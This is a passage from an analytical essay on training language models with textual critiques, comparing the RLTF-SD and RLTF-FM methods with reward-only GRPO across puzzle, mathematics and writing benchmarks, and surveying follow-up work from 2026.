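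Song and colleagues prove that the first-attempt baseline introduces no bias, but the proof relies on importance weights, which their final method, RLTF-SD, omits. Without the weights, RLTF-SD also trains the model towards any other features its post-critique answers share. To guard against one such habit, they instruct the model in the second-attempt prompt not to mention the critique or its earlier answer.

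RLTF-SD can't guard against answers that are right for poor reasons. In a Knights and Knaves example, the model writes 14 steps in its second attempt, mostly repeating that it must look for contradictions, and then states who is lying. The answer is correct, but none of the steps derives it, and RLTF-SD would still reward the model for imitating all 14.

### Predicting the critique while learning from rewards

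RLTF-FM doesn't train first attempts to imitate second ones. It applies reinforcement learning to both attempts and adds the loss

$$-\lambda\log p(f\mid c,x_0)$$

with $\lambda=0.2$. This is the loss of critique fine-tuning, used here as a supplement.

The argument for predicting the critique starts from the fact that a model learns little when rewards are rare. If a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of attempts succeed, it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0$ attempts to tell which way to adjust the model's parameters along even one direction. Llama initially solved 0.1% of Binary Matrix puzzles, so it would need around 1,000 attempts, but a training step has only 256 first attempts. By contrast, a critique of a failed attempt provides a training target for each token in the critique.

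Song and colleagues also argue that training on rewards can leave parts of the model almost unchanged. A language model turns a question and an answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, which it uses both to choose answers and to predict critiques. Training on the few successful attempts may change the representation in only a few similar directions. Learning to predict critiques would change it in other directions, and the model could then use what it learned from the critiques when it answers.

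They prove a version of this for a simplified model. Let $w$ be the parameters of the representation, and let $\Pi$ pick out the directions about which successful attempts say little. After $T$ steps of critique prediction,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Pi(w_T-w_0)\|^2=\rho^2\lambda^2\big(T\,\mathrm{tr}(\Pi C\Pi)+T^2\,\|\Pi m\|^2\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the step size, and $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the critique loss's gradients. The second term dominates in the long run if the model's predictions are wrong in a consistent way. So the representation does move in the directions that rewards neglect.

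The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. The attempts always come from the untrained model, the critic picks from a fixed set of critique types, and the analysis uses the gradients at the starting point throughout. The paper also assumes, without proof, that the critique gradients reach the neglected directions. Moving in those directions need not improve the model, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't prove any gain in reward. Text unrelated to the attempts could satisfy the same conditions. The theorem makes it plausible that critiques supply a signal where rewards don't, but only experiments can show that the signal is useful.

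### Results on first attempts

The table gives first-attempt results after training. The puzzle and mathematics scores are the share of correct answers, and the writing scores run from 1 to 10. DAPO and DeepMath are two sets of training problems. The reward-only columns show GRPO with one attempt per question and GRPO with two attempts, where the second attempt follows a critique.

| Test | Before training | Rewards only, one attempt | Rewards only, two attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
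|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
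| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat both kinds of reward-only training on every test. The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics, partly because reward-only training got stuck. On Shortest Path, single-attempt GRPO ended up answering "infeasible" for every grid, so its score of 0.385 is probably close to the share of grids that have no route. The two-attempt version scored almost the same on first attempts and may have done the same.

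Two-attempt training alone usually improved first attempts very little, but it taught the model to use critiques. On Shortest Path, second attempts reached 0.836 while first attempts stayed at 0.384. RLTF-SD and RLTF-FM closed most of the gap between first and second attempts. After RLTF-FM, the model scored 0.880 on Knights and Knaves without a critique and 0.910 with one.

Binary Matrix is a large exception. Two-attempt training raised first-attempt accuracy there from 0.125 to 0.950 without any extra loss term, and critique prediction added less than 3 points. This fits poorly with the theory behind RLTF-FM, which implies that critique prediction should have mattered most on this puzzle because rewards were rarer than on any other test. Each method was run only once, so chance may have decided which runs got stuck in a bad strategy.

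The second-attempt scores also show how much RLTF-SD relies on reinforcement learning. Before training, critiques raised Llama's accuracy from 0.376 to 0.583 on MATH500, but only from 0.058 to 0.119 on Knights and Knaves, and not at all on the other two puzzles. On those two puzzles, the untrained model would have produced almost no successful corrections for fine-tuning. RLTF-SD could succeed because the model was learning to follow critiques while it learned to answer correctly without them.

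### Reasoning and writing

RLTF-FM scored higher than RLTF-SD on all three puzzles and on MATH500 with both training sets. The AIME results are effectively ties, since a difference of 0.005 is a small fraction of one problem in a test of 30. RLTF-SD scored higher on both writing tests.

The pattern is suggestive but not firm. The puzzle tests have 200 problems each, so the leads of 7.5 and 7.8 points on Shortest Path and Knights and Knaves are each about two standard errors. The lead on Binary Matrix is negligible. The two writing tests used the same models, trained only on LitBench stories, so together they reflect one training run per method.

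In the paper, Song and colleagues write that RLTF-SD does better in writing because answers with and without a critique are more alike, which makes the teacher easier to imitate. They write that RLTF-FM does better in mathematics and reasoning because the feedback is "more subjective" and so easier to predict, though they presumably meant "objective". On their project page, they say only that the prediction loss is easier to optimise on those tasks.

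A simpler explanation may be that some critiques contain the solution. In the paper's mathematics example, the student has to maximise a sum of cubes and makes a mistake in the last addition. The critique redoes the addition and gives the correct answer, 56,841. The Shortest Path critique lists the whole route. As in critique fine-tuning, predicting such critiques is also practice at solving the problem. But a critique of a story doesn't contain a better story. A model could predict perfectly that a critic will call the ending rushed and still not know how to write a good one, whereas a rewritten story shows how. If this explanation is right, critiques are the better training targets when they include the solution, and corrected outputs are better otherwise.

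The size of the writing gains depends on the baseline. The fairer baseline is two-attempt reinforcement learning, because RLTF-FM includes it. Compared with that baseline, critique prediction raised the WritingBench score from 6.29 to 6.39, a negligible gain.

LitBench scores may also reflect the judge's preferences as much as the quality of the stories. The researchers tried Feedback Descent, which improves the model's prompt without changing its parameters. With 20 training examples, it scored 8.25 on LitBench, nearly as high as RLTF-FM and well above reward-only training. But it scored 5.30 on WritingBench, below the untrained model. A short prompt was apparently enough to convey what the LitBench judge liked, without making the model a better writer in general. RLTF-SD's gains on both tests are therefore more convincing than its LitBench score alone.

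### Reducing the critique to a verdict

Song and colleagues also replaced the critique with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. RLTF-SD did worse on both first and second attempts with this verdict than with full critiques, on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500. The change made little difference to first attempts for two-attempt GRPO on Knights and Knaves, as one would expect if that method passes on little of the critiques' content.

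The content of the critiques therefore mattered for RLTF-SD. The test doesn't show which content mattered, because replacing a critique with a verdict removes both the explanation of the mistake and any part of the solution. The test also covers only imitation. It would be more interesting to run it on RLTF-FM, because having the model predict only "correct" or "incorrect" would show how much of the method's gain comes from learning to judge answers. Weston's early network had done much worse when the replies it predicted were only "right" or "wrong".

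Separating the effect of explanations from that of solutions requires runs that differ only in the feedback. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a reference solution with step-by-step feedback on the student's own answer, keeping the model, loss and training settings fixed. However, its critic reads the reference solution before writing the feedback, so the feedback could still contain parts of the solution.

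### Self-critique at test time

A model trained with RLTF-FM can write both answers and critiques, so it can criticise and revise its own work when no other critic is available. In tests on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, it did this for up to five rounds.

The researchers compared two ways of training a model to criticize its own work. In the first, which uses only rewards, the model critiques and revises its attempt during training, and the reward for the revised answer reinforces the critique. In mathematics, this led to the same improvement at test time as GRPO without any practice at self-criticism. The second method adds a loss for predicting Qwen's critiques. It led to a clearly larger improvement, most of which came in the first few rounds.

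Wang and colleagues found almost no benefit when a model trained only on critiques criticised its own answers. The difference may be that RLTF-FM also trains the model to revise, since knowing what is wrong with an answer is of limited use to a model that has never practised fixing one.

### What the comparison can't settle

The critic, Qwen, was far stronger than the student, Llama, so some of what Llama learned may be Qwen's knowledge of mathematics and logic, passed on through critiques. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, which is to train Llama on Qwen's own solutions to the same problems. The researchers say that such imitation isn't an option for the most capable models, which have no stronger model to learn from, but those models would have no stronger critic either. It's unclear whether RLTF would still work if the critic were only as good as the student.

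No human wrote any of the critiques, and collecting them from people at this scale would be hard. A training step can require 256 critiques, and the Shortest Path run lasted at least 616 steps. The ILF annotators took about three minutes per critique, so at their speed the work would take up to 8,000 hours. People are also less consistent than a single model following a fixed prompt, so their critiques should be harder to predict. The researchers expect noisy or subjective feedback to need filtering.

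The researchers tested each loss only in combination with reinforcement learning, which they weighted differently in the two methods. According to the paper's settings, reinforcement learning had a weight of 0.1 in RLTF-SD, rising to that value from zero in the mathematics runs, and apparently had full weight in RLTF-FM. Some of the difference between the methods could therefore come from this weighting, especially on puzzles, where the reward is reliable. The researchers also didn't train a model with both losses together, although the method allows it. All of the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model that was already well behind the best models when the paper appeared.

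### Later work in 2026

*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two losses and removes the rewards. Its method, SELF, trains agents that use software tools. After each action, the model learns to predict what the tool returned. The tool's output is also the feedback for self-distillation, as in SDPO.

The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in simulated customer service for a shop. Success means completing a task at least once in four tries. The last column is the model's accuracy at predicting tool outputs.

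| Training | Tasks completed (%) | Outputs predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 32 |
| Self-distillation only | 29.4 | – |
| Prediction only | 20.1 | 37 |
| Both | 38.7 | 73 |
| GRPO with rewards | 33.3 | – |

Combining the two losses gained 11.5 points, far more than their separate effects would suggest, and beat reinforcement learning that had access to rewards. Prediction alone made the model worse, especially in AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate apps. There it cut the completion rate from 16.7% to 5.5%, while training on both losses raised the rate to 32.1%.

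Guo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of learning reinforce each other. Oddly, though, a model trained only to predict tool outputs barely got better at predicting them. With no loss on its actions, the model may have started to act badly and so collected poor examples to learn from. If so, the result shows less about the value of prediction than about the need to keep the agent acting well during training. Reinforcement learning does this in RLTF-FM.

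Tool outputs also differ from critiques because they show what happened, not what the agent should have done. The explanations that Light and colleagues used do evaluate decisions, which may be why they worked as the only training target.

The researchers also had GPT-6 Astra label each turn in a fixed set of attempts as correct or incorrect, then checked which turns became more likely after ten updates. Training on explanations made 32.4% of correct turns more likely, but only 21.2% of incorrect ones. For GRPO, the figures were 44.1% and 45.3%. So the model seems to have learned something from the explanations about which of its actions were good, although it was never trained to repeat any of them. This is better evidence than the representation theorem that predicting critiques is linked to acting well.

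In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), critiques from a fixed model raised training accuracy to 0.5, compared with about 0.4 for GRPO, but progress then stopped. Accuracy on test problems improved only marginally. Training the critic together with the student worked better. RLTF also used a fixed critic but achieved much larger gains on puzzles. One likely reason is that it adds a loss designed to carry the critique's content over to first attempts.

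*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) adapts RLTF-SD to simulating how people behave, where feedback is noisy and concerns several qualities at once. A judge model first turns the raw feedback into a reflection, which the teacher reads in place of the feedback. The method also groups first and second attempts together and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If half of the first attempts and all of the second attempts succeeded, each second attempt would get a weight of 0.25, compared with 0.5 in RLTF-SD.

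Of the follow-ups, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) comes closest to using human critiques. Its method learns from the messages people send after an unsatisfactory answer. In its example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains that they wanted only one word. The method works like SDPO, using the complaint as feedback to lower the probability of the superfluous words. Users write such messages anyway, so they cost nothing to collect. But this method is also self-distillation, and none of these follow-ups compares self-distillation with predicting what a human critic would say.
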